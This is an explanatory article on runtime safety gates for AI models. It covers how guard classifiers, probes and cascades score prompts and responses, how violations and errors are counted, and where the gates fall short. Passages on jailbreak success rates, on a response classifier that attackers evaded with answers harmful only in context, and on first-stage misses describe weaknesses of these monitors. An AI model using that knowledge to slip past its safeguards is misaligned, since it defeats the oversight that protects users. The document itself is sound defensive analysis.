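# Runtime safety gates for language, speech and image models: how they work and how their violations are counted

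## What a runtime safety gate is

A runtime safety gate is a filter around an AI model that is already in use. It checks what users send to the model or what the model produces, then allows, blocks or redirects it. "Runtime" means that the gate works on live requests rather than during training. Its operator can change it without changing the model. Companies also call these filters guardrails, content filters, moderation layers or safety classifiers, and the terms overlap. A guard model is one component of the gate, a trained classifier (often itself a language model) that supplies the gate's score or label.

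### The five parts

Every gate has an item it inspects, a policy, a score, a threshold and an action. The item may be a prompt, a response, a picture, a recording, or a prompt and its response judged together. The policy is a written set of rules on what the system may not accept or produce. The score estimates how likely the item is to break those rules, or how serious the violation is, and the gate acts when the score is above the threshold.

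Commercial products use much the same structure. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, where customers run AI models, a guardrail consists of "controls", each of which specifies a risk, where to scan for it and what action to take if it is found. For hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, the customer also picks a severity threshold. The "low" setting blocks more than "high" because it flags everything from low severity upward, while "high" flags only the most severe content. (Microsoft's own table labels "low" the least restrictive setting, which looks like a mistake.) For agents, meaning systems in which a model operates other software, Microsoft also offers scans of the instructions sent to a tool and of what the tool returns. If a customer puts a violence control only on an agent's input and output, the agent's tool calls are not scanned for violence.

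Where a guard model does the scoring, it takes in the item and the policy and returns a judgment. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, write this as a function:

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

Here x is the item, G is the policy, y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", c is the list of violated categories and e is a written explanation. Many guard models return only some of y, c and e. According to the model page hosted by NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for text and images, returns "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a category code if the label is "unsafe".

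Neither output contains a number, but a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. An operator who uses only the printed word is still applying a threshold of roughly one half, because the model prints whichever of the two words is more likely.

### One request from start to finish

When a user types a question into a chat service, the service splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and an input check scores the prompt against the policy. If the score is below the threshold, the prompt goes to the main model, which writes a response one token at a time. An output check then scores the response, and the user sees it if it passes. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems work roughly this way, and each of the two checks requires a separate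 run of the guard model. A check can also use several classifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs both the prompt and the response through an ensemble of them.

Some systems add further stages. In its April 2026 safety card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes an upstream stage that refuses requests that break policy. If a request passes, a monitor model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies checks all the text and images going into the image generator, and blocks generation if any of them violate policy. The monitor also checks the generated picture before the user sees it. A request can therefore fail at three points, and by the last one the system has already used the compute to make the picture. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, has four stages: a check on admission, a routing decision based on what the user seems to want,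 retrieval of supporting evidence, and a check on release.

When a service streams a response, it sends the text to the user while the model is still writing it, so the output check has no finished text to score. One solution is to hold back each chunk of text, scan it and then send it, which adds some delay. This is the default on Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. NVIDIA's guardrail software also works in chunks, which are 200 tokens long by default, according to the company's *Working with Streaming Output*.

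The alternative is to send each token immediately and let the filter run behind. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, customers who choose this option get the warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, roughly the length of a long paragraph. The application then has to erase that text from the screen. The user may have already read a violation when the filter catches it, but it will still count as a success in a tally of blocked items.

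### Gates and trained refusals

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. A trained refusal can look the same to the user as a gate's block, but the model generates it token by token, like any other output. A gate operates outside the model, and when it blocks something, the caller typically gets an error message or nothing.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, measured system-level and model-level refusals separately. Their benchmark has 6,802 risky requests for models that handle both text and images. They counted a system-level refusal when the service returned an error or no output, and a model-level refusal when the model's text declined the request. They identified model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters of each response for phrases such as "sorry" and "i cannot". This method is crude, but they report that manual inspection supported it. On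 tasks with text output, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model and most of Gemini 2.5's from the system around it. On tasks with image output, both services refused only at the system level. The open-source models showed no sign of a working filter. These models date from 2025 and the pattern may well have changed since, but the results show that a low violation score can reflect the surrounding system as well as the model.

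The response to a blocked request varies by provider. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the caller receives a successful response with empty content and the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic returns error codes for input that fails validation, and refusals written by the model itself arrive as standard text, according to its *Handle streaming refusals*. At Microsoft, a filtered prompt produces an error, while a filtered response comes back as a success with the finish reason "content_filter". Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, converts Anthropic's "refusal" to "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

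The form a block takes in the response affects what a tester counts. A tester who counts only error codes will conclude that Anthropic's classifiers never block anything, while one who searches responses for apologies will find an empty string and may record it as a glitch.

The distinction also matters to the operator. Changing what a model has learned to refuse requires more training, which Zhu and colleagues argue takes time and computing power and can damage the model's reasoning. Changing what a gate blocks requires only a new policy or threshold. However, a gate built on an external guard model has access only to the text that enters and leaves the main model, not to what happens in between.

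### What a gate can do with a flagged item

The simplest actions a gate can take are to accept and to reject. Microsoft's guardrails for models can also accept content but attach a note about the detected risk, leaving the customer's application to handle it.

A gate can also hold an item until a person has reviewed it. This suits uploaded files better than live conversations, where the user is waiting. Anthropic's consumer apps do something similar without a human reviewer. If the user has turned off automatic model switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

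Redaction removes the offending part and passes the rest. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) proposes redaction for private data in the output of scientific systems, such as patient identifiers or the locations of critical infrastructure. It works when the violation is a piece of text that can be removed on its own, but would be little use against a response that is harmful as a whole.

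The last action is fallback, in which a different model, usually a less capable one, answers the flagged request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it applied fallback to requests about developing frontier AI models, at first without telling users. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) in June that such requests would "visibly fall back" to the older Opus 4.8. Developers using Anthropic's interface can name up to three fallback models, which the system tries in order, and the response identifies the model that answered. If all the fallback models decline, the request remains refused.

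Fallback makes blocked requests harder to count because the user still gets an answer and sees no refusal. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may also send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute model without running the original model, so there can be more downgraded answers than times a classifier fired.

### Signals other than plain text

Some gates use a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes each token. A probe, which is a small classifier attached to the main model, can read these activations and check them for signs of harm. An external guard model has no access to them.

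An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of an item, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. To clean up their benchmark, Lee and colleagues treated two phrases as duplicates when the cosine of their embeddings exceeded 0.80. Pictures can be embedded too, and a suitably trained model can place pictures and phrases in the same space, so that software can measure how close a photograph is to the words "a weapon". Some models also turn pictures into tokens. Janus-Pro, one of the models in the UniSAFE tests, builds an image as a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens.

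Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text that a text gate can check, but the transcript leaves out the sound of the voice. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs classifiers over the prompts, frames of the finished video and transcripts of the audio.

Most of these pieces are older than today's chatbots. Gates developed from the classifiers that social platforms ran on users' posts. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, came with a checker that compared the embedding of each finished picture with the embeddings of a fixed list of unwanted concepts and blanked the picture on a close match. Early text guardrails relied mainly on hand-written rules, which Zhu and colleagues say adapted badly to new policies and missed a good deal. In 2023 Meta released the first Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned on safety data to moderate conversations between people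 and AI systems, and many later guard models follow its design.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a tester runs a gate on 1,000 prompts. Reviewers have already applied the policy and labeled 200 of them violations and 800 allowed. The gate blocks 180 of the violations and 40 of the allowed prompts.

| | Gate blocks | Gate lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 180 (correct rejections) | 20 (false acceptances) | 200 |
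| Allowed prompts | 40 (false rejections) | 760 (correct acceptances) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Papers often call a false acceptance a miss or a false negative, and a false rejection a false positive or an over-refusal. The standard measures all come from this table:

- Recall is the share of violations that the gate blocks: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of allowed prompts that it blocks: 40 / 800 = 5%.
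- Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really are violations: 180 / 220 = 82%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) = 0.86.

The flag rate, the share of prompts the gate acts on, is 220 / 1,000, or 22%. Accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct, is 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a gate that let every prompt through would score 80%.

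F1 leaves out the 760 correct acceptances and gives equal weight to a missed violation and a wrongly blocked customer, which few operators would do. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of violations in the test set, and both fall if violations are rarer than the one in five assumed here. Papers also report different metrics. Meta gives recall, the false positive rate and F1 for Llama Guard 4, whereas Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy and F1. A reader can calculate F1 from recall, the false positive rate and the share of violations in the test set, but can't recover those two rates from F1 alone.

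Published results sometimes omit part of the table. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 sorts the results of adversarial prompts into safe images, unsafe images blocked and unsafe images shown, with no column for legitimate requests that the system blocked. Anthropic warns developers that harmless work can trigger every one of its named subject categories, from cybersecurity to machine learning. As of September 2026, it charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. Biology is one of these and cybersecurity is not, so presumably the cybersecurity classifier produces more false positives, though the company gives no rates there.

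*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit on output checks for a language model that can produce any finite sequence of characters. A guard that runs on a computer can avoid both blocking acceptable outputs and passing violations exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a rule like "never print this telephone number", but not for "never print a program that would delete files when run", because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program.

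Under an undecidable policy, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, an engineer could list them as exceptions and so have the perfect guard that the proof rules out. The theorem limits what a vendor can guarantee, but it doesn't give an error rate. A gate under such a policy might still go wrong only once in a million real requests.

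## What counts as a violation

In the worked example, reviewers had already sorted the 1,000 prompts into violations and allowed prompts. To do this, reviewers need a written policy and a way to apply it to items that are hard to classify. They also need to distinguish violations from flags, which are the gate's decisions, and from harm, which is the damage done to people.

### Violations, flags and harm

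Suppose a homework service for children bans swearing, and a student types a swear word with a digit in place of one letter. The guard model misses it, the chatbot ignores it and nobody else reads it. The prompt still violated the policy, even though it was not flagged and did no harm.

Suppose a nurse asks a general chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The policy allows medical questions, but the guard model returns "unsafe" and the gate blocks the prompt, so the nurse looks up the dose in a reference book. The gate flagged a prompt that was harmless and did not violate the policy.

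Harm can also occur with no violation and no flag. A chatbot might give wrong advice about a medicine and make the user ill. If the policy has no rule about medical accuracy, a gate that enforced the policy perfectly would let the response through. Real policies have gaps like this. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared moderation systems for use in Singapore and ignored predictions in any category outside its own six, such as medical advice and personal information.

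Flags are easy to count because the software logs them. Counting violations requires someone to read the items and apply the policy, and counting harms would require an operator to know what users did afterwards.

Even "flagged" needs a definition, because a classifier can give conflicting outputs for the same example. LionGuard 2, built by Tan and colleagues, has one output for safe or unsafe and separate outputs for its six categories. The overall output conflicts with the category outputs in about 4% of examples. Deriving the overall output from the categories would remove the mismatch, but the developers keep the separate output because it performs better.

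### Categories learned in training

With a fixed taxonomy, the developers of a guard model list harm categories, label training examples by category and train the model to reproduce the labels. Most existing guard models work this way, according to *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). An operator can ignore a category, but can't add one or change what it covers without retraining the model. A model that classifies instructions for scanning a network as a cyber offense will do so for both a security firm and a school.

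Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that there is no single correct set of categories to build in. The same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

One partial remedy is a middle label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues against using only "safe" and "unsafe" labels because people with different policies interpret them differently. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading).

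The choice makes a large difference. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) scored the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard both ways, changing only the meaning of one label. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, the strict reading raised recall from 35% to 83% and lowered precision from 98% to 90%. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark it lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.68. On SORRY-Bench it raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.80, but Tan and colleagues note that SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe prompts, so a stricter reading can't lower F1 there.

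### A policy written as a question

The alternative is to give the guard model the policy together with the item. Shieldstral, which the French AI company Mistral released in August 2026, works this way. It has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it can run on a single 16 GB graphics processor.

Each request to Shieldstral has three fields. The instruction describes the context and how strict to be. The query is one yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The document is the item itself: a prompt, a response, an exchange, or an image with or without text. The model processes all of this once, and the software then reads the raw scores for just two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no". If these scores are z_yes and z_no, the safety score is

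s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score s is 0.5 when the two raw scores are equal and about 0.88 when "yes" leads by 2. Mistral's tests use a threshold of 0.5. Each score applies to only one question, so an operator with ten rules has to either run ten queries or write one broad question and not learn which rule the item broke.

A model trained in the ordinary way might answer "yes" to any unpleasant text, whatever the question. To prevent this, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless passages so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. They then paired each passage with a question about each of the two categories, so that the right answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. This process produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples.

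Shieldstral was tested on unfamiliar policies using a second taxonomy of 52 narrow categories and a fixed set of questions written for it. Different language models generated the test items. Each question came with passages that matched it and passages that matched a neighboring category instead. For example, a question about deliberate physical harm came with one passage describing an assault and another describing a kidnapping, for which the correct answer was "no".

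Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 94.1%.

Calvi and colleagues also report how much each stage of training contributed, using a separate validation set. Before any safety training, the base model never answered "yes", and its accuracy was 37.8%. It follows that about 62% of the items were violations, and that a gate that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 77%. This puts the other results in a different light:

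| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets and rewritten passages | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final blend of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The version trained on public data had a lower F1 than flagging everything would, because it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the rewritten passages fixed the low recall, but judging by the accuracy figures, this version wrongly flagged about half of the allowed items. Mistral's final model averages the parameters of both versions with those of an ordinary instruction-following model, which gets a small weight. It wrongly flagged about one allowed item in eight. The ability to follow a new question seems to come mostly from the rewritten passages and the averaging, and much less from the very large public datasets.

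The policies in this test were only partly unfamiliar, since ten of the twelve top-level groups have a rough counterpart in the training taxonomy. Almost every passage was also harmful in an ordinary sense, including those for which the right answer was "no". Companies often want to ban things most people consider harmless, such as remarks about a competitor's products, and the test provides little evidence about rules like that.

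### Checking rule by rule

SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and takes a list of rules instead of one question. In its slow mode, it summarizes the item, then checks the rules one at a time, marking each as hit, not hit or not applicable and giving the evidence. The final answer is either "safe", or "unsafe" plus the title of the broken rule. An item that no active rule covers should be labeled "safe", even if it is harmful.

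When the slow mode makes a mistake, an operator can use its reasoning to see whether the model misread the item or misapplied a rule. Shieldstral gives only a single number, so an operator can't tell which happened. The slow mode takes about 7.3 seconds per item. A fast mode skips the reasoning and takes 0.43 seconds, but still names a rule. A hybrid mode averages 0.67 seconds, but when it is confident it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", without naming a rule.

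Bai and colleagues built 2,000 examples in four equal groups to test whether SingGuard follows the rules it is given. They changed the rules so that some items kept their usual label and others switched. The table gives the accuracy of SingGuard's slow mode and of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for text and images.

| Usual label | Change to the rules | Correct label now | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
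|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule covers the item in place of the old one | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | No active rule applies | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | The rule it broke is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | A new rule bans it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard's average is 74.15%, against 64.65% for the general model. All of the gain comes from items the gate should block. For all groups combined, recall rises from 45% to 66%, while the false rejection rate rises from 16% to 18%.

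The bottom row matters most to an operator who wants to add a rule. SingGuard missed violations of a new rule 43% of the time when the rule banned something the model normally treats as safe, compared with 24% when it covered something the model already treats as unsafe. The categories learned in training evidently still influence the verdict after the written policy changes.

Shieldstral's 91.3% and SingGuard's 74.15% are not comparable, because one is an F1 score and the other an accuracy, and the test items differ. SingGuard's test includes bans on content that is harmless by ordinary standards, which probably explains much of its lower figure.

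### The line moves with place

Policies, and the language people use to break them, also differ between countries. Everyday writing in Singapore often mixes English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a form called Singlish, which has its own slang and abbreviations. GovTech, the government's technology agency, developed LionGuard 2 for this setting, and the government uses it on its AI Guardian platform to check prompts and responses.

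The policy has six categories: hateful content, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct. Four of them have two levels of severity. Hateful content, for instance, divides into discriminatory remarks and hate speech. Misconduct divides into what is "not socially acceptable", which depends on the society, and what is illegal.

LionGuard 2 turns the text into an embedding using a model from OpenAI and passes it to a small classifier. For each category with two levels, the classifier estimates two probabilities:

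p₁ = P(the text reaches at least Level 1)

p₂ = P(the text reaches Level 2)

Anything at Level 2 has also reached Level 1, so p₂ can't exceed p₁. A service for schools could act on p₁ and a service for adults on p₂. The same sentence could then count as a violation in the school service but be allowed in the adult one, even though both use the same classifier.

On the Singlish part of the RabakBench benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1%, compared with 69.6% for Amazon's Bedrock guardrails, 64.0% for OpenAI's moderation service and 60.6% for Llama Guard 4. On OpenAI's own English benchmark, LionGuard 2 scored 70.5%, lower than OpenAI's service at 77.1% and Llama Guard 3 at 82.2%. LionGuard 2 also scored lower than Google's Model Armor on RabakBench's Tamil text, 66.6% to 73.4%.

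LionGuard 2 may lead on Singlish because the other systems don't understand the slang, or because their vendors define violations differently. The scores don't separate these two explanations. Some of the LionGuard 2 researchers also created RabakBench, which uses the same taxonomy. Tan and colleagues had to map every other system's categories onto their own six, so a competitor could lose points for correctly following its own policy.

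Language does seem to account for much of it. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums and 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, even though an AI model had relabeled the English data. Training on both gave 81.5%.

### Hard cases

**Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer.** Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a picture of a locked electrical distribution box. The model's reasoning explains in detail how to get past the lock, but its final answer recommends calling a professional. A gate that reads only the question and the answer will probably accept the exchange.

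Xiang and colleagues built a guard model, GuardTrace-VL, that judges the question, the reasoning and the answer together. Harmful reasoning counts as a violation only if the policy covers it. If users can see the reasoning, it gives them the same instructions that a harmful answer would. If the service hides it, harm is much less likely, but an operator may still want to ban harmful reasoning because a later change to the product could expose it.

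The researchers' labels are 0 for safe, 0.5 for potentially harmful and 1 for harmful. About 40% of the test items are harmful and 14% potentially harmful. For the main comparison, the researchers counted both groups as violations because most guard models give only two labels. Violations therefore make up about 54% of the test set, but would make up about 40% if the potentially harmful items were counted as safe.

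A news photograph of a street after a bombing contains violence but doesn't promote it. The operator of a children's app may want to block it, but a news archivist wouldn't. If a policy mentions only "violent images", the decision depends on what the guard model learned in training.

Bai and colleagues included a similar problem in their benchmark, which has 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 legitimate ones that touch on sensitive subjects, such as medical or artistic pictures. The guard model LLaVAShield caught 99% of the unsafe images but also flagged about two-thirds of the legitimate ones, so its precision was only 34%. SingGuard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 96% and flagged about 15% of the legitimate images. LLaVAShield is designed for long conversations that include pictures, so it may perform better on those than on single images.

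**A quoted slur.** A teacher pastes an abusive message into a chatbot and asks how to report it. The message contains a slur, but the teacher is not using it against anyone. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the verb in the policy. A gate is likely to answer yes to "Does this text contain hate speech?" but should answer no to "Does this text promote hatred?" Shieldstral's training questions include both kinds of wording.

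It is less clear whether guard models distinguish quoting harmful text from endorsing it. The near misses in Shieldstral's test differ in the type of harm, such as assault and kidnapping, not in whether the writer endorses it. SingGuard's training data includes rules with exemptions, which an operator could use to allow quotation, but the 2,000-item test only adds and removes whole rules. Neither result shows how often a gate would wrongly block the teacher.

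**A refusal can repeat the request without violating the policy.** If a user asks how to make a weapon at home and the chatbot replies that it can't help with making a weapon at home, the response doesn't break the policy, though the request may. One of Shieldstral's training examples is very similar. The instruction is to be strict and flag borderline cases, the question is whether the response promotes physical violence, and the correct answer is "no".

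If a policy treated an exchange as unsafe whenever either half was unsafe, it would count every correct refusal of a harmful request as a violation. Shieldstral's training data uses this kind of rule for pictures with accompanying text, where it misses harm found only in the combination.

Some guard models do much worse on responses than on requests. Bai and colleagues tested models on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that look dangerous. IBM's Granite Guardian had an F1 of 0.73 on the requests and 0.30 on the responses, while SingGuard's largest version scored about 0.91 on both. Bai and colleagues think weaker models react to the harmful intent of the request and don't check whether the response gave any help. This is plausible, but F1 would also be lower if a smaller share of the responses were violations.

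### When labelers disagree

To measure a gate, someone has to label the test items, and labelers don't always agree. Xiang and colleagues had three AI models label each example as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the final training set of 9,862 examples, all three models agreed on 4,625 (47%), two agreed on 4,950, and each gave a different label on 287. The researchers had already filtered and balanced this set, so the rate of agreement in the raw data may be different. Human labelers might also disagree more or less often than the models did.

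The split votes put a limit on how well any gate could agree with the labelers. If two labelers say "harmful" and one says "safe", a gate can give only one answer, so at best it matches two of the three. A gate that always chose the most popular label would match

(4,625 × 1 + 4,950 × 2/3 + 287 × 1/3) / 9,862 ≈ 81%

of the individual votes, and no gate could do better. The limit would be higher with only two labels, because some of the splits are between "potentially harmful" and "harmful".

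Most benchmarks hide this by giving each item one official label. A gate can then score 100% in principle, but some of the official labels may be wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels and a the gate's true accuracy. If the two kinds of error are independent, and there are only two labels, the accuracy that a tester measures is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect gate would score 90%, and a gate that is right 95% of the time would score 86%. A gate can score above 90% only by repeating some of the labelers' mistakes, which can easily happen if the training and test labels come from the same source.

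An error rate of 10% is plausible for automatic labeling. Bai and colleagues report that their labeling system, which combines several AI models, was more than 90% accurate on a set that people had labeled. Xiang and colleagues compared one model's labels with those of experts on 150 examples and found 90% agreement. When they replaced their detailed instructions with Llama Guard's default ones, agreement fell to 62%. Recall rose to 86%, but precision was only 46%, meaning that more than half of the items the model labeled harmful were not harmful according to the experts. The items and the model were the same, so the whole difference came from the wording of the instructions.

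Using several labelers helps if their mistakes are independent. If three labelers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Adding labelers doesn't help much when the policy is vague, because they then tend to make mistakes on the same items. Xiang and colleagues had three experts check every model-proposed label in their test set.

Developers often discard items when labelers disagree. Tan and colleagues dropped training texts on which their three AI labelers didn't agree. Calvi and colleagues removed public training examples when a language model disagreed with the existing label, because many of those labels were wrong, and they filtered test items the same way. This removes real mistakes but also borderline cases such as the quoted slur. Shieldstral's 91.3% is therefore a score on items that two language models agreed on, while a gate in live use also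 has to decide items they would disagree on.

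## What the gate reads: the prompt, the response or the model's activations

Two gates with the same policy can give different verdicts on the same conversation because they read different parts of it. A gate can check the prompt, the response, or both together. It can also use a probe to read the protected model's activations.

### The four positions

| What the gate reads | What it lacks | Added cost | When it can first act |
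|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The model's answer | One classifier run per prompt | Before the model writes anything |
| Response only | The request behind the answer | One run at the end, or several along the way | Once there is some text to judge |
| Whole exchange | The model's internal state | The same runs, with more text to process | Before the model writes anything, then throughout |
| Activations | A written policy it can consult | Very little | Once the model has processed the prompt |

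A prompt check can stop a request before the main model starts computing an answer, but it has to classify the request before there is an answer to examine. This is hard in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt checks on such requests. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to look for attacks. It missed about 9% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach.

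A response check judges what the model wrote, so it doesn't need to block a bad request that the model has already declined. But many answers are hard to interpret without the prompt; for example, "Yes, but use about half as much" could be about salt or explosives.

An exchange check reads both the prompt and the response, but its classifier has more text to process. Cost is a problem for any gate that runs a second language model. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the protected one to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service.

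Using activations takes much less extra computation because the protected model already computes them. At each token, they reflect the prompt and the response so far, so a probe that reads them during the response also classifies the exchange. A probe that reads them only up to the end of the prompt, like those Kramár and colleagues built, is a prompt check.

Probes take little compute, but only someone with access to the model's internals can attach one, which rules out most companies that rent a model over the internet. A simple probe's policy is also fixed in training, unlike Shieldstral's, and a probe trained on one model won't work on another.

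### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have used all four positions at one time or another. These guard models are trained on synthetic conversations that Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the guarded model may help with. The versions described here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%.

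That version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier did not see the prompt, so attackers could evade it by getting the model to write answers that were harmful only in light of the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model writes anything, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time taking the prompt and the earlier text into account. The classifier stores its computations for earlier text, so it processes only the new tokens in each batch.

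The researchers reused their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to read whole exchanges. This made the safeguards about 50% more expensive, because an even smaller model had previously read the responses.

Anthropic compared the two designs by offering rewards to outsiders who could break them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 0.019 such vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the old design and 0.009 in the exchange classifier, though the second figure is based on only two vulnerabilities.

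### The cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues first use a classifier that needs less compute to read every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to the compute-intensive classifier, which makes the final decision.

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first classifier on an exchange, c₂ the cost of running the second, and p the share of traffic that the first passes on. The average cost per exchange is

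C = c₁ + p × c₂

In Anthropic's system the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, then

C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's cost, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade costs 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything. At these prices, it would save money as long as the first stage passed on less than two-thirds of the traffic.

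The reported reduction in compute is larger when compared with the original exchange classifier, a factor of 5.4. Much of it comes from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which together cut compute by a factor of 3 without the cascade. Multiplying 3 by the cascade's 2.3 would give 6.9 rather than 5.4. The difference may come from rounding or from overheads that the simple formula leaves out.

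A cascade also changes the error rates. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one takes only a little computing time and the user never notices it. If the first stage passes on 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage blocks 1% of those, the false rejection rate is 0.1%. But the second stage can't catch violations that the first stage misses. If each stage catches 95% of the violations it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%, and improving the second stage can't raise that above 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests.

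### The linear probe

Since the first stage accounts for most of the cascade's cost, the obvious next step is to make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, about the simplest classifier that can read activations. At token t, the probe computes

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is a single list of the model's activations at that token, joined end to end across all its layers. W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

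The probe requires very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The researchers made two changes to this basic design. One deals with isolated spikes. A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless text, so during training they average the raw scores, z_t = W · ψ_t + b, over a window of 16 tokens:

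z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose one token has a raw score of 8 and the 15 before it have scores of −2. Without averaging, the probe would put the probability of harm at 99.97%. The average of the 16 scores is −1.4, which corresponds to about 20%. A harmful passage should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. In the researchers' tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, they instead use a running average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

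The other change concerns what the probe learns from each example. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a probe that works during a response has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry lesson, then one turns to making a weapon while the other remains a lesson. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labeled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for the opening toward 50%, although the opening is harmless in both.

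To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token by the probe's own score there:

Loss = Σ_t w_t × ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The term ℓ is the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The weights w_t add up to 1. How strongly they concentrate on the highest scores depends on τ, which the researchers set to 1.

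Suppose a harmful exchange has two tokens, with an averaged score of −4 for the opening and +4 for the harmful part. The opening has a loss of about 4, because its score marks it as harmless but the exchange is labelled "harmful". With equal weights, the loss for the exchange would be about 2. With the softmax weights, the opening counts for only 0.03% and the loss falls to about 0.02, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to it.

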